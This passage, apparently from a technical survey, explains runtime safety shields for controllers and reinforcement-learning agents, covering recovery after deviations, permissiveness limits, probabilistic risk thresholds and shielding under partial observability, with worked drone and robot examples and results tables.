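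Suppose the operator orders the drone to watch waypoint 12, which lies in the restricted zone, and the planner commands it to stay there. The shield has to override this command and sends the drone to waypoint 15. The planner still records the drone at 12. When it next commands a flight to 13, the drone cannot get there directly from 15, so the shield routes it through 14. If the operator then orders another look at waypoint 12, the planner's route again starts from the wrong position. An unlucky sequence of orders can keep the planned and actual positions apart forever, so the shield cannot guarantee that they will match again within any fixed number of steps.

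If recovery from a particular error can be guaranteed within some number of steps, an *admissible* shield recovers within that number. Otherwise, it chooses a correction that would end the deviation as soon as possible for at least some possible future outputs. For example, suppose the drone is at 14 while the planner assumes it is at 13. Once the operator lets the drone loiter at 13 for a step, it catches up and the shield can stop deviating. Admissible shields also keep trying to recover if new errors occur during recovery, so they need no fail-safe mode.

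The guarantee is weaker, since it sets no time limit if the orders are unfavourable. Humphrey and colleagues argue that an operator and a planner are not trying to defeat the shield, which is reasonable here, although the method still analyses the worst case for the other inputs. Much of the difficulty also arises because the planner does not know where the drone is. A planner that read the drone's position before each command could plan from waypoint 15, and the deviation would end with its next legal command. The reinforcement-learning agents of Alshiekh and colleagues observe the resulting state at each step, so the long recoveries that are a problem with hardware shields are less of a concern for them.

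### Adding up the deviation

Wu and colleagues proposed *burst-error* shields because k-stabilizing shields handle several errors in a row poorly. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (Pandya and Wakankar, 2020) describes and extends the idea. A burst-error shield has no recovery period. At each step, it chooses a legal output that differs as little as possible from the system's output, for example in the fewest signals.

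This measure can disagree with k-stabilization. Suppose again that the farm road has green and the controller turns both roads green. Keeping only the farm road green changes one light in the controller's output, and turning both roads red changes two, so the burst-error shield chooses the first. If the controller then outputs green for the highway alone, the shield must deviate again to insert the red phase. A 1-stabilizing shield must turn both roads red at the start, because only then can it pass on any legal output that follows. It changes more lights in the first step but won't have to deviate again unless the controller makes another error.

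Pandya and Wakankar propose a shield that minimizes the total deviation over the next H steps, averaged over all possible inputs. Setting H = 0 gives the burst-error shield. They also introduce the *e,d-shield*, which may deviate at most d times in any stretch of the run that contains at most e errors.

The comparison of shield types used one rule with a time limit. After each request r, a signal p must hold until q occurs, and q must occur within five steps. In the paper's example, r means that a drone enters hostile airspace, p that it stays invisible, and q that it reaches its target. Each shield received random signals, and the comparison measured the long-run share of steps at which the shield left the output unchanged and the largest number of consecutive steps at which it could deviate while the system itself was satisfying the rule.

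| Shield | Share of steps unchanged | Longest deviation without a current error |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on deviation | 0.25 | unlimited |
| k-stabilizing, k = 3 | 0.60 | 3 |
| k-stabilizing, k = 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| e,d-shield, e = 1, d = 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| e,d-shield, e = 1, d = 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Any of these types, minimizing with H = 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Any of these types, minimizing with H = 10 | 0.86 | 0 |

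The 0.25 in the first row is what chance would give, since the output consists of two binary signals and a shield that ignores the system matches one random combination in four. A higher k gives a worse result because k only limits how long the shield may deviate, and nothing else in the definition penalizes longer deviations.

Once Pandya and Wakankar added explicit minimization, the tool produced the same shield for every type of limit at a given H, though they point out that theory does not guarantee this. They tested a single rule, and a system with random outputs breaks it far more often than a working controller would, so the table is more useful for ranking the shields than for predicting how much deviation to expect in practice.

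Minimizing the deviation at each step, with H = 0, also makes a shield maximally permissive, because leaving a safe output unchanged gives the smallest possible deviation. With a longer horizon, the shield may not be maximally permissive. For example, suppose the water tank is half full, the valve is closed and free to switch, and each second an agent proposes "open" with probability 0.1 and "close" with probability 0.9. If the agent now proposes "open" and the shield allows it, the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, and the shield will overrule "close" 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times on average. If the shield instead blocks "open" now and for the next two seconds, it will make 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 corrections on average. A shield that minimizes the expected number of corrections over these three seconds therefore blocks a safe action.

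Such a shield interferes least by a reasonable measure but is not maximally permissive. Pandya and Wakankar's framework remedies this with a constraint that forbids a new deviation as long as the system makes no error, and their k-stabilizing and e,d-shields include it. In their experiment, the minimizing shields avoided such deviations even without the constraint.

### The nearest safe action

When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a velocity, a shield can measure how far a substitute lies from the proposal. A common choice is to execute the closest safe action, which engineers call projecting the action onto the safe set. If the agent proposes a in state s, the shield executes

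a′ = the action b in Safe(s) for which ‖b − a‖ is smallest

where Safe(s) is the set of safe actions and ‖b − a‖ is the distance between two actions. (Heck and colleagues also call their rescaling of probabilities a projection, but it involves no distance between actions.) A safe proposal has distance zero to itself, so this shield leaves it unchanged and is as permissive as its safe set allows.

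The safe action nearest to the agent's proposal can still be a poor one. Suppose a robot that can move at up to 1 metre per second in any direction proposes to go due east at full speed, and a wide pillar stands directly in front of it. Every velocity without an eastward component is safe. The closest of these to the proposal is standing still, at a distance of 1, while going north at full speed is √2 ≈ 1.41 away. The shield therefore stops the robot, the agent proposes east again, and the robot stays in front of the pillar indefinitely. If two steps north would clear the pillar, that detour would have a total deviation of about 2.83, which the stationary robot exceeds on its third step.

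The nearest safe action also depends on the units. Suppose a car can avoid a collision by slowing down by 2 metres per second or by turning 5 degrees. In these units, slowing down is the smaller change. If the angle is in radians, the turn is only 0.087, and the same formula makes the car turn. The designer therefore has to decide how to weigh steering changes against speed changes, because the safety rule doesn't specify this.

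## When can no shield be both safe and maximally permissive?

For a safety property that tolerates no risk, the shield that keeps the agent in the winning region is both safe and maximally permissive. Such a shield may not exist for other kinds of rule, including those that require something to happen eventually and those that accept a small probability of failure.

The obstacle in both cases is that a shield must decide from only the history so far and the agent's next proposal, while the rule concerns everything the policy might do. Heck and colleagues describe this as *history mixing*. If a shield allows every policy in some set, it also allows any policy whose finite histories could each have come from a policy in that set, because it has no reason to intervene at any step. Mixing is harmless for safety properties, but for the other two kinds of rule, a mixture of acceptable policies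 can be unacceptable.

### Reaching the charger eventually

Suppose the robot's corridor has a charger in cell 4, cell 5 is closed off, and the rule is F charger, meaning the robot must eventually reach the charger. As with the other liveness rules, a shield that sets a deadline blocks some policies that would reach the charger later, and a shield without one lets the robot wait forever.

Bernet and colleagues show that only safety games, and games equivalent to them, have a maximally permissive strategy. Suppose an infinite play loses even though it never leaves the winning region. For every finite beginning of that play, some winning strategy follows the play up to that point and then departs from it. A maximally permissive strategy would have to include all of these strategies, so it would permit every beginning of the losing play, and so the losing play itself. A game can therefore have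 a maximally permissive strategy only if staying in the winning region is enough to win.

Bernet and colleagues instead propose the merely permissive strategy, which must include every memoryless winning strategy but not necessarily the others. They prove that one always exists in a parity game, where each position carries a whole number and the agent wins an endless play if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. Any LTL specification can be turned into such a game. In the charger example, cells 1 to 3 get the number 1 and the charger gets 0. A robot that never reaches the charger loses because only 1s recur, while one that reaches it stays there and wins because 0 recurs forever.

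The construction adds a counter that goes up by one for each step the robot spends in a cell numbered 1, and returns to zero at the charger. The counter may not exceed 3, the number of such cells. This turns the parity game into a safety game with the rule "the counter never overflows", which the usual backward search can solve. (With more odd numbers in the game, each gets its own counter, and a visit to a smaller number resets the counters of the larger ones.)

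The limit is 3 because of the policies the strategy has to include. A memoryless policy always takes the same action in the same cell, so if it returned to a cell before reaching the charger, it could loop forever. A successful one therefore visits each of the three cells at most once and reaches the charger within three steps. The resulting strategy for the corridor is as follows.

| Robot starts in | Steps needed | Steps it may waste |
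|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 2 |

This adds a deadline that the rule does not contain. A counter limit of 10 would also give a winning strategy and would permit more, and a limit of 100 would permit more still. Bernet and colleagues make the same observation about one of their games, where a strategy can permit a risky move if the play has passed through a certain position fewer than five times, or fewer than any other fixed number of times.

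Finding the permissive strategy takes little extra computation. The time bound matched the best one known in 2002 for just finding the positions from which the agent can win. Storing the strategy takes one counter value per position, the highest from which the agent can still win (0, 1 and 2 for the three cells above).

Another way to get a definite answer is to give each strategy a score. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) scores a strategy by the average number, or total weight, of the moves it blocks along a play. Any two strategies can then be compared, even if neither includes the other. Computing the most permissive strategy by this measure is in both NP and coNP, which is usually taken as a sign that it is not among the hardest problems in NP. However, the designer chooses the weights, and different weights can change which strategy counts as most permissive.

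### Paying for interference

One way to decide when a shield should step in is to assign one cost to violations and another to the shield's interference, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) computes shields for traffic lights this way, using an MDP with two cost functions. One covers performance, such as the cars' waiting time, and the other covers interference, such as 1 for every changed action. The shield overrules the learned controller when the expected improvement outweighs the interference cost.

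In the corridor, suppose the penalty is 1 for overruling the robot and 0.05 for each step it waits next to the charger. At each step, the robot sets off by itself with probability q. If it has just proposed "stop" and the shield never intervenes, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.05/q. With q = 0.1 this is 0.5, so leaving the robot alone gives the lower penalty. With q = 0.02 it is 2.5, so the shield should send the robot to the charger now.

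The second robot would have reached the charger on its own with probability 1, so the shield interferes with a policy that almost surely satisfies the rule. Penalties for waiting and intervening determine when to intervene, but they do not make the shield maximally permissive, and they require an estimate of q. Without one, a cautious designer might let the robot wait for 20 steps, until the penalty for waiting equals the penalty for one intervention, and then overrule it. The total penalty is then at most twice what it would have been with hindsight, but the shield has a deadline again.

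If the agent's policy is probabilistic, a shield can also adjust its probabilities without setting a deadline. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) builds post-shields that shift some of the agent's probability towards moves that make progress on the liveness rule. An enforcement parameter controls the strength of this shift, and an operator can change it during a run, for example when the battery is low. The shields start from strategy templates, which compactly describe infinitely many winning strategies.

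Suppose, in a simplified version, that the robot in cell 3 always proposes "stop", and the shield moves a tenth of the probability to "east". The chance that the robot is still in cell 3 after 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and it tends to zero over time, so the robot reaches the charger with probability 1. Any smaller positive amount, such as a hundredth, would also work, though the robot would take longer. If the shield moved none, the robot would stay in cell 3 forever, so there is again no least amount of interference that satisfies the rule.

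The lack of a maximally permissive shield may matter little in practice if any small setting will do. Anand and colleagues prove that a suitable setting brings the shielded policy's expected reward as close as desired to the best unshielded reward, provided the agent can get from any part of the winning region to any other. A very small setting makes the expected wait very long, so a robot whose battery is running out needs a deadline. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that if the agent is sure to keep exploring every allowed action, the shield only has to keep it out of states from which success is impossible.

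### A test for each action

Rules that tolerate some risk are common because risk often can't be eliminated. A drone in strong wind, for example, may have no action that rules out a collision. Such rules set a safety threshold, the highest acceptable probability of reaching a bad state.

Shields for such rules usually start from two quantities. V_min(s) is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from state s that any policy can achieve. Q_min(s, a) is the probability of reaching one if the agent takes action a in s and behaves as safely as possible from then on. The best-known construction is the δ-shield, which Heck and colleagues credit to Jansen and co-authors (2020). For a number δ between 0 and 1, it allows action a in state s if

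δ · Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

and otherwise restricts the agent to the safest actions. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0, it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

Each test covers a single step and assumes safe behaviour afterwards, so the risks can accumulate. Heck and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as a drone flight with two legs and a landing. The landing fails with probability 0.1 whatever the drone does. On each leg, the drone can take a shortcut, which has a crash probability of 0.1, or a detour, which has none. The safety threshold is 0.2.

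The safest policy takes both detours, so V_min is 0.1 throughout. Taking one shortcut and then following the safest policy gives a crash probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is within the threshold, but taking two shortcuts gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which exceeds it. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the shortcut on each leg, because 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 is less than 0.1. On a flight with ten such legs, it would allow all ten shortcuts, and a drone that took them all would crash with probability 1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69.

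No value of δ makes the shield allow exactly one shortcut, although the threshold would permit either one alone. The shield allows both if δ is at most 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.526 and neither if it is higher.

The δ-shield can also fail in one step, because its test does not include the safety threshold. If the safest action carries a risk of 0.1, another carries 0.15 and the threshold is 0.1, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows the second action, even though it breaks the threshold however the agent behaves later. When V_min is zero, the shield can instead be too strict. Any positive δ blocks every action that carries risk, so the δ-shield is the same as the classical one, even if the threshold is generous. An additive variant, which allows a fixed amount of extra risk instead of a factor, avoids the second problem but, like the δ-shield, does not bound the total risk.

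### Should past risks count?

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a thought experiment to set out the choices in designing a probabilistic shield. An agent must keep its probability of reaching a bad state within four steps to at most 0.1. It can take a cautious action, A, or a risky one, B, and any policy that takes B at most once meets the requirement. The designer must choose whether the shield should let the agent take B in the second state, S1.

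- Option 1 is to allow B, since the agent can still meet the requirement by taking A from then on.
- Option 2 is to allow B only if the agent did not take it in the first state.
- Option 3 is never to allow B there.

Suppose that B leads to a bad state with probability 0.08 each time and A never does. Taking B once is acceptable under a tolerance of 0.1, but taking it twice fails with probability 1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15, and taking it four times fails with probability about 0.28. A shield that follows option 1 allows all four, because it applies the full tolerance afresh at each step.

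The article nevertheless chooses option 1. Its shield classifies an action as safe if the lowest achievable probability of failure within the next h steps after that action is at most the threshold. The horizon h might be the length of the mission or the life of the battery. Without a horizon, a failure that has even a tiny chance of happening at every step would eventually happen with probability 1, so the shield would be almost as strict as a classical one. Option 3 is feasible in this example, but in other models it can leave the agent with no allowed action even where safe policies exist.

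According to the article, option 2 tends to be conservative and is hard to compute. If the agent took B in the first state and nothing went wrong, the danger is over. But a shield that counts the past risk still blocks B, so the agent may have to take long detours for the rest of the run. This seems needlessly strict if we consider only the present state.

However, the requirement limits the probability of failure for the whole run, as judged before it starts, so runs in which the first gamble failed count too. A policy that gambles again whenever it survives breaks the limit. In this example, Option 2 is the only one of the three that enforces the requirement without blocking more than necessary, provided the agent doesn't randomize. Option 1 instead requires that the agent still have an acceptable way to continue at every step. A designer may prefer that rule, but it allows a total risk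 far above the stated threshold.

### An impossibility proof with five states

Even a shield that remembers past risks cannot always be both safe and maximally permissive. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both strong safety (it makes every policy safe) and strong permissiveness (it leaves every safe policy unchanged).

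Their example for a threshold of 0.5 can be pictured as a robot in a lift that takes it to floor 1 or floor 2, each with probability 0.5. On either floor, the robot can be careful, which always ends safely, or reckless, which always ends in a fall. The five states are the lift, the two floors, the safe ending and the fall. There are four deterministic policies.

| On floor 1 | On floor 2 | Probability of a fall | Within the threshold? |
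|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| reckless | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| careful | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

A shield that makes every policy safe must change the fourth policy on at least one floor, because the robot has no choice to make in the lift.

If the shield changes the proposal "reckless" on floor 1, it also changes the second policy, which is safe. The two policies arrive on floor 1 with the same history and make the same proposal there, so the shield receives the same input and must respond the same way. If it instead changes "reckless" on floor 2, it changes the third policy, which is also safe, for the same reason. Either way, the shield fails to allow a safe policy, which proves the theorem for this threshold.

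The same argument works for other thresholds with a different first step. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the robot could fall immediately with probability 0.05, reach each floor with probability 0.05, and end safely with probability 0.85. The total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when the robot is reckless on at most one floor.

The history does not show the shield what the robot would have done on the other floor. The problem disappears with a threshold of zero, because a reckless action on floor 1 then makes a policy unsafe whatever it does on floor 2. The theorem also depends on defining a shield as a function of the history and the current proposal. A program that read the agent's whole policy in advance could leave safe policies alone and correct only the unsafe one. But it would have to verify each new policy, and a learning agent's policy may change with every update.

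### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield has no information about what the agent would do on branches the run did not take, so Heck and colleagues define two shields with opposite assumptions. The *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible on those branches, and the *pessimistic* shield assumes that it behaves as dangerously as possible. Both keep a running total that depends on the agent's probabilities at each step as well as on the actions it took.

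The optimistic shield adds up the *incurred risk*. Writing s_k for the state at step k, d_k for the probabilities with which the agent chooses its action there, and P_k for the probability of having reached that point along this path, the total is

incurred risk = Σ P_k · (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k))

where the sum runs over all steps so far, including the current proposal. Each term measures how much riskier the agent's choice was than the safest one. The shield allows the proposal as long as the total does not exceed a budget, the threshold minus V_min of the starting state.

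The pessimistic shield adds up the *incurred safety*. V_max and Q_max are the counterparts of V_min and Q_min for an agent that behaves as dangerously as possible:

incurred safety = Σ P_k · (V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k))

It allows a proposal once this total reaches V_max of the starting state minus the threshold. Until then, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

Suppose the drone on its first leg proposes to take the shortcut with probability 0.5 and the detour with probability 0.5. If it behaves safely afterwards, the risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. This is within the budget of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the optimistic shield allows the proposal.

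For the pessimistic shield, the worst policy takes both shortcuts and crashes with probability 0.271. If the drone makes its mixed choice now and takes the shortcut on the second leg, it crashes with probability 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. The incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405, but the shield requires 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so it blocks the mixed choice and sends the drone on the detour. The detour gives an incurred safety of 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, which is enough for the shield to allow any choice on the second leg.

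Both shields make errors because of their assumptions. A drone that makes the mixed choice and then always takes the detour crashes with probability 0.145, which is safe, but the pessimistic shield changes this policy. The optimistic shield also allows a drone to make the mixed choice and then always take the shortcut. The incurred risk then rises to 0.045 + 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0855 on the branch that began with a shortcut and to 0.045 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09 on the branch that began with a detour. Each total is within the budget of 0.1, but the two branches together bring the crash probability to 0.2305, above the threshold.

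In the lift example, the optimistic shield has a risk budget of 0.5. Being reckless on one floor uses exactly that much, so the shield allows recklessness on both floors, and a robot that is reckless on both is certain to fall. The pessimistic shield allows only "careful" on either floor.

Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield has strong permissiveness and weak safety, while the pessimistic shield has strong safety and weak permissiveness. The optimistic shield intervenes once the choices along the observed path rule out every safe policy, so any single observed run could have come from a safe policy. The pessimistic shield intervenes only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far. They compare the optimistic shield to presuming an agent innocent until proven guilty, and the pessimistic shield to presuming it guilty until proven innocent.

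### Saturated shields

A *saturated* shield is a safe shield that cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Saturated shields always exist, unlike maximally permissive ones, but for MDPs with cycles the proof relies on the axiom of choice and does not provide an algorithm.

One can derive the saturated shields for the lift directly. Let p₁ be the probability that the robot is reckless when it reaches floor 1, and p₂ the same for floor 2. It falls with probability 0.5p₁ + 0.5p₂, so a policy is safe if p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. The shield has to judge the floors separately, so it can divide this allowance in advance. For any number p from 0 to 1, it can allow

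p₁ ≤ p on floor 1 and p₂ ≤ 1 − p on floor 2.

Every allowed policy then satisfies p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. The shield is saturated because raising either limit would also allow a policy that uses the higher limit on one floor and the full limit on the other, and its sum would exceed 1. (Heck and colleagues print the limit for the second floor on the safe action, apparently by mistake. With p = 0.5, their formula would allow p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 1, and the robot would fall with probability 0.75.)

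There are infinitely many such shields, and none of them allows everything that another allows. With p = 1, the robot may always be reckless on floor 1 but never on floor 2. With p = 0.5, it may be reckless half the time on each floor, which rules out the safe policy of always being reckless on floor 1 and always careful on floor 2. The choice among them depends on where recklessness earns more reward, which the safety rule doesn't specify. So the earlier argument for maximal permissiveness, that the designer need not know the reward, no longer works when some risk is acceptable.

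Heck and colleagues base the choice on the agent's behaviour. Their *offline* shield starts from the classical shield and checks a log of the agent's proposals one by one. It adds a proposal to the allowed choices if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the threshold. The result depends on the order of the log. In the lift, if a robot's reckless choice on floor 1 comes first in the log, the shield allows it and from then on blocks recklessness on floor 2.

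The *online* shield does the same while the agent is running and updates itself after each episode, so it blocks a risky proposal the first time but may allow it in later episodes. Updating at every step would be unsafe. In the lift example, a reckless robot would find the allowance unused whether it arrived on floor 1 or floor 2, and would use all of it there. The robot would then fall in every possible run, even though each run looks acceptable on its own.

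### How much the new shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models with 15 to about 87,000 states: a 5-by-3 corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power-management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out, and two drone-delivery problems on grids of 13 by 8 and 21 by 15 cells. They tested three agents on each model at three safety thresholds, for a total of 36 combinations. The greedy agent maximized reward without regard to safety, the timid agent had learned from rewards that favoured safe choices, and the random agent chose each available action with equal probability.

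They measured, over 50 steps, the probability of reaching a bad state and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The table gives the shares for a threshold of 0.2. The offline shields used a log of one million steps, and the online shield's figures come from simulations.

| Model and agent | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
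| Corridor, greedy | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.735 | 0.936 | 0.968 |
| Corridor, timid | 0.125 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Corridor, random | 0.733 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.190 | 0.215 |
| Power, greedy | 0.479 | 0.771 | 1 (unsafe) | 0.870 | 0.908 |
| Power, timid | 0.063 | 0.981 | 1 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| Power, random | 0.131 | 0.798 | 1 | 0.831 | 0.841 |
| Small drone, greedy | 0.240 | 0.207 | 1 (unsafe) | 0.538 | 0.656 |
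| Small drone, timid | 0.014 | 0.554 | 1 | 0.810 | 0.855 |
| Small drone, random | 0.962 | 0.722 | 0.839 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Large drone, greedy | 0.912 | 0.160 | 0.915 | 0.733 | 0.743 |
| Large drone, timid | 0.016 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Large drone, random | 1 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.763 | 0.766 |

The new shields do best with the greedy agent on the small drone model. The classical shield allows only about a fifth of the agent's actions. The additive δ-shield allows all of them, so the drone crashes with probability 0.240, as it would with no shield. The offline shield allows about two thirds and lowers the crash probability to 0.200, the maximum allowed. The online shield allows a little over half and lowers it to 0.160.

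In other cases, the new shields allow practically the same share of actions as the classical shield, as with the timid power-management agent and the random agents on both drone models. The gain can also disappear at stricter thresholds. With a threshold of 0.05, the offline and classical shields both allow the greedy agent in the corridor 0.020 of its actions, although on the small drone model the offline shield allows the greedy agent 0.259, compared with 0.207 for the classical shield.

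Six of the twelve agents in the table already meet the threshold of 0.2 without a shield. A strongly permissive shield would not block any of their actions, but the offline shield blocks about 16% of the random power-management agent's actions and 14% of the timid small-drone agent's. Some of this blocking may be due to the limited log, since the method reaches a saturated shield only in the limit.

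Although the additive δ-shield has no guarantee, it stays within the limit in ten of the twelve rows at a threshold of 0.2, and in seven of those ten it allows more than the offline shield. But over all 36 combinations it exceeds the threshold in 12, once only narrowly (0.052 against 0.05). A designer who has the full model can check a δ-shield against a fixed agent before using it, but has to repeat the check whenever the agent changes. The ordinary δ-shield behaved exactly like the classical shield throughout, because V_min was zero at the start of every model.

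The optimistic and pessimistic shields performed as expected from their assumptions. The pessimistic shield's shares differed from the classical shield's by at most 0.004. Under the optimistic shield, the random agent on the large drone model reached a bad state with probability about 0.785, even with a threshold of 0.01.

The random agents probably gain so little because the offline and online shields decide separately for each complete history. A random agent seldom repeats a long path, so a decision about one path rarely helps with the next. Heck and colleagues also tried a *memoryless* shield, which decides by the current state alone, so its decisions apply to every path through that state. At a threshold of 0.2, it allowed the random agent 0.812 of its actions on the small drone model, against 0.722 for the offline shield, and all of its actions on the power-management model. But it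 allowed the greedy agent only 0.239 of its actions on the small drone model, against 0.656 for the offline shield. A memoryless shield has to account for the agent possibly taking an allowed risk every time it returns to the same state.

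## Why does a shield that is most permissive on its model still block safe actions?

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is most permissive only relative to its abstraction. It blocks safe actions when the abstraction allows for events that never happen, as in the water tank example. A shield can also block safe actions because its model treats different states as the same, or because the agent cannot tell from its sensors which state it is in.

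### Counting blocked commands in a small room

Suppose a drone flies at a fixed height in a room of 4 by 4 cells. A pillar fills the north-eastern cell of the four inner cells. The drone can hover or fly one cell north, south, east or west, and a command to fly into an outer wall leaves it where it is. It must never hit the pillar.

The 15 free cells have five commands each, which makes 75 combinations of cell and command. Four of these send the drone into the pillar, one from each neighbouring cell, so a shield with an exact model allows the other 71. Each of the following shields is as permissive as its own model allows.

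| What the shield's model contains | Combinations allowed | Safe combinations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position, still air | 71 | 0 |
| Cells merged into blocks of 2 by 2 | 52 | 19 |
| A possible gust from any side after each command | 55 | 16 |
| The drone's column but not its row | 61 | 10 |
| No position reading at all | 15 | 56 |

With merged cells, the north-eastern block contains the pillar, so the whole block is unsafe in the model, including its three free cells. The shield therefore blocks "east" everywhere in the north-western block and "north" everywhere in the south-eastern one, although only one cell in each block borders the pillar.

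Designers merge states because a continuous position or speed has infinitely many values. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) lays a grid over such a state space and counts a cell as safe only if all of it is safe. The result is "the most permissive shield" for that grid. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) proves that its shield keeps the maximal set of safe policies on the abstraction, and notes that this set becomes less conservative as the cells shrink. But smaller cells mean more states, and according to *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), a grid that is too fine makes the computation intractable, while one that is too coarse may leave no controller to find. Merging all 16 cells of the drone's room into one would leave no controller, because the only block would contain the pillar. The paper changes the coordinates so that a coarse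 grid fits the system better.

In the model with gusts, the drone may not end a command in any of the four cells beside the pillar, because a gust could then push it into the pillar. Four otherwise safe commands end in each of these cells (one is to hover there), so the shield blocks 16 more combinations of cell and command. If the room has no draughts, the shield is over-blocking all 16, and the designer can fix this by correcting the model.

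If the drone's sensor reports only the column, the shield has to consider every row, so it blocks "east" throughout the column west of the pillar, "west" throughout the column east of it, and both "north" and "south" in the pillar's own column. The 61 in the table applies when the drone has just been switched on. If it then goes to the westernmost column and flies north three times, it must be in the northernmost row, and from then on its commands determine its position exactly. A shield that remembers those commands can allow the full 71 again.

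With no position reading, the drone might be in any free cell. Moving in any direction would hit the pillar from one of those cells, so the shield allows only hovering, which gives no information about where the drone is.

### Tracking where the agent may be

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023, combined this kind of memory with deep reinforcement learning, in which the agent is a neural network. They model the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. A *belief* is the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed and done. Its *support* is the set of states with a probability above zero. After action a and observation z, the support B becomes

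B′ = {s′ : a can lead from some state in B to s′, and s′ can produce z}

For the drone in the westernmost column, each command to fly north shrinks the support, from four cells to three, then two, then one.

The shield allows an action only if every support that may follow it is winning, meaning that some policy can still satisfy the rule from there. The calculation requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. Leaving out the likelihoods doesn't change the result for rules that demand a probability of exactly zero or one, because two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both not winning.

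Carr and colleagues use *reach-avoid* rules, which require the agent to reach a target with probability 1 and never enter certain bad states. The shield can keep the agent away from bad states and from dead ends, where success is no longer certain, but it cannot make the agent go to the target. Carr and colleagues therefore prove success only for *fair* agents. If a fair agent keeps returning to a state, it keeps trying every action the shield allows there. For example, an agent that gives each allowed action some fixed positive probability is fair. From every winning support, some sequence of allowed actions can lead to the target. This agent repeatedly has a chance of following such a sequence, so it eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

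The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. A fully trained agent that always picks the action it rates highest is usually not fair, and the shield then guarantees only that the agent avoids the bad states.

A conservative abstraction is enough for the half of the rule about avoiding bad states, as it was for the water tank. But the half about reaching the target requires a model with exactly the real transitions, because otherwise the model's only route to the target might use a transition that the real system doesn't have.

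The experiments covered six grid worlds with 37 to 5,976 states, and each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds to compute. The table gives the average number of violations across the six worlds over 5,000 episodes, for agents trained with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
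| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the last two rows, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. Fading it out means applying it with a probability that falls from 1 to 0, so the agent experiences the penalties for bad actions a few at a time. This removes an over-cautious shield after training, but the agent then has no safety guarantee.

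Shielding also sped up learning where accidents ended episodes early. In the Obstacle world, a maze of traps in which the agent doesn't know its starting cell, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. Giving the agent the belief support as an extra input helped less than shielding it. In Obstacle, a shielded agent with only the raw observations clearly outperformed an unshielded one that received the observations, the belief support and the list of allowed actions.

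The effect of allowing no risk was clearer in two of the worlds. In Evade, an agent has to get past a faster robot to an escape door, and the shield blocks some moves that would very rarely end in a collision. Unshielded agents made these moves, rarely collided, and earned almost as much reward. The shielded agent could often choose an equally good move, or scan the grid to shrink the support. In Refuel, a rover with uncertain movements has to cross a grid on a limited battery. The shield sends it back to recharge before there is any chance of it being stranded, so it may need several attempts to cross. When episodes were very short, the unshielded agent did better because it risked running out of power and often reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the shielded agent never reached it. The difference faded as episodes grew longer.

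These results depend on small, correct models and on sensors that rule out most states. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) shows that a shield based on supports alone can be too conservative to use when an agent recognises its state with a neural network, as an aircraft does when it steers along a taxiway by camera. If the network confuses two positions even once in a thousand images, both positions enter the support, which doesn't record how likely each one is. If the drone's camera could mistake any cell for any other, its readings would never shrink the support.

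Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep the probabilities, as intervals estimated from labelled data. Their shield allows an action if, under every belief that fits the intervals, the action is safe with at least some chosen probability β. Suppose the drone is in the westernmost column with probability 0.995 and immediately west of the pillar with probability 0.005. A support-based shield blocks "east", while theirs with β = 0.99 allows it. The designer has to accept a small risk, and the version with a proven guarantee is too slow for the largest models they tested.

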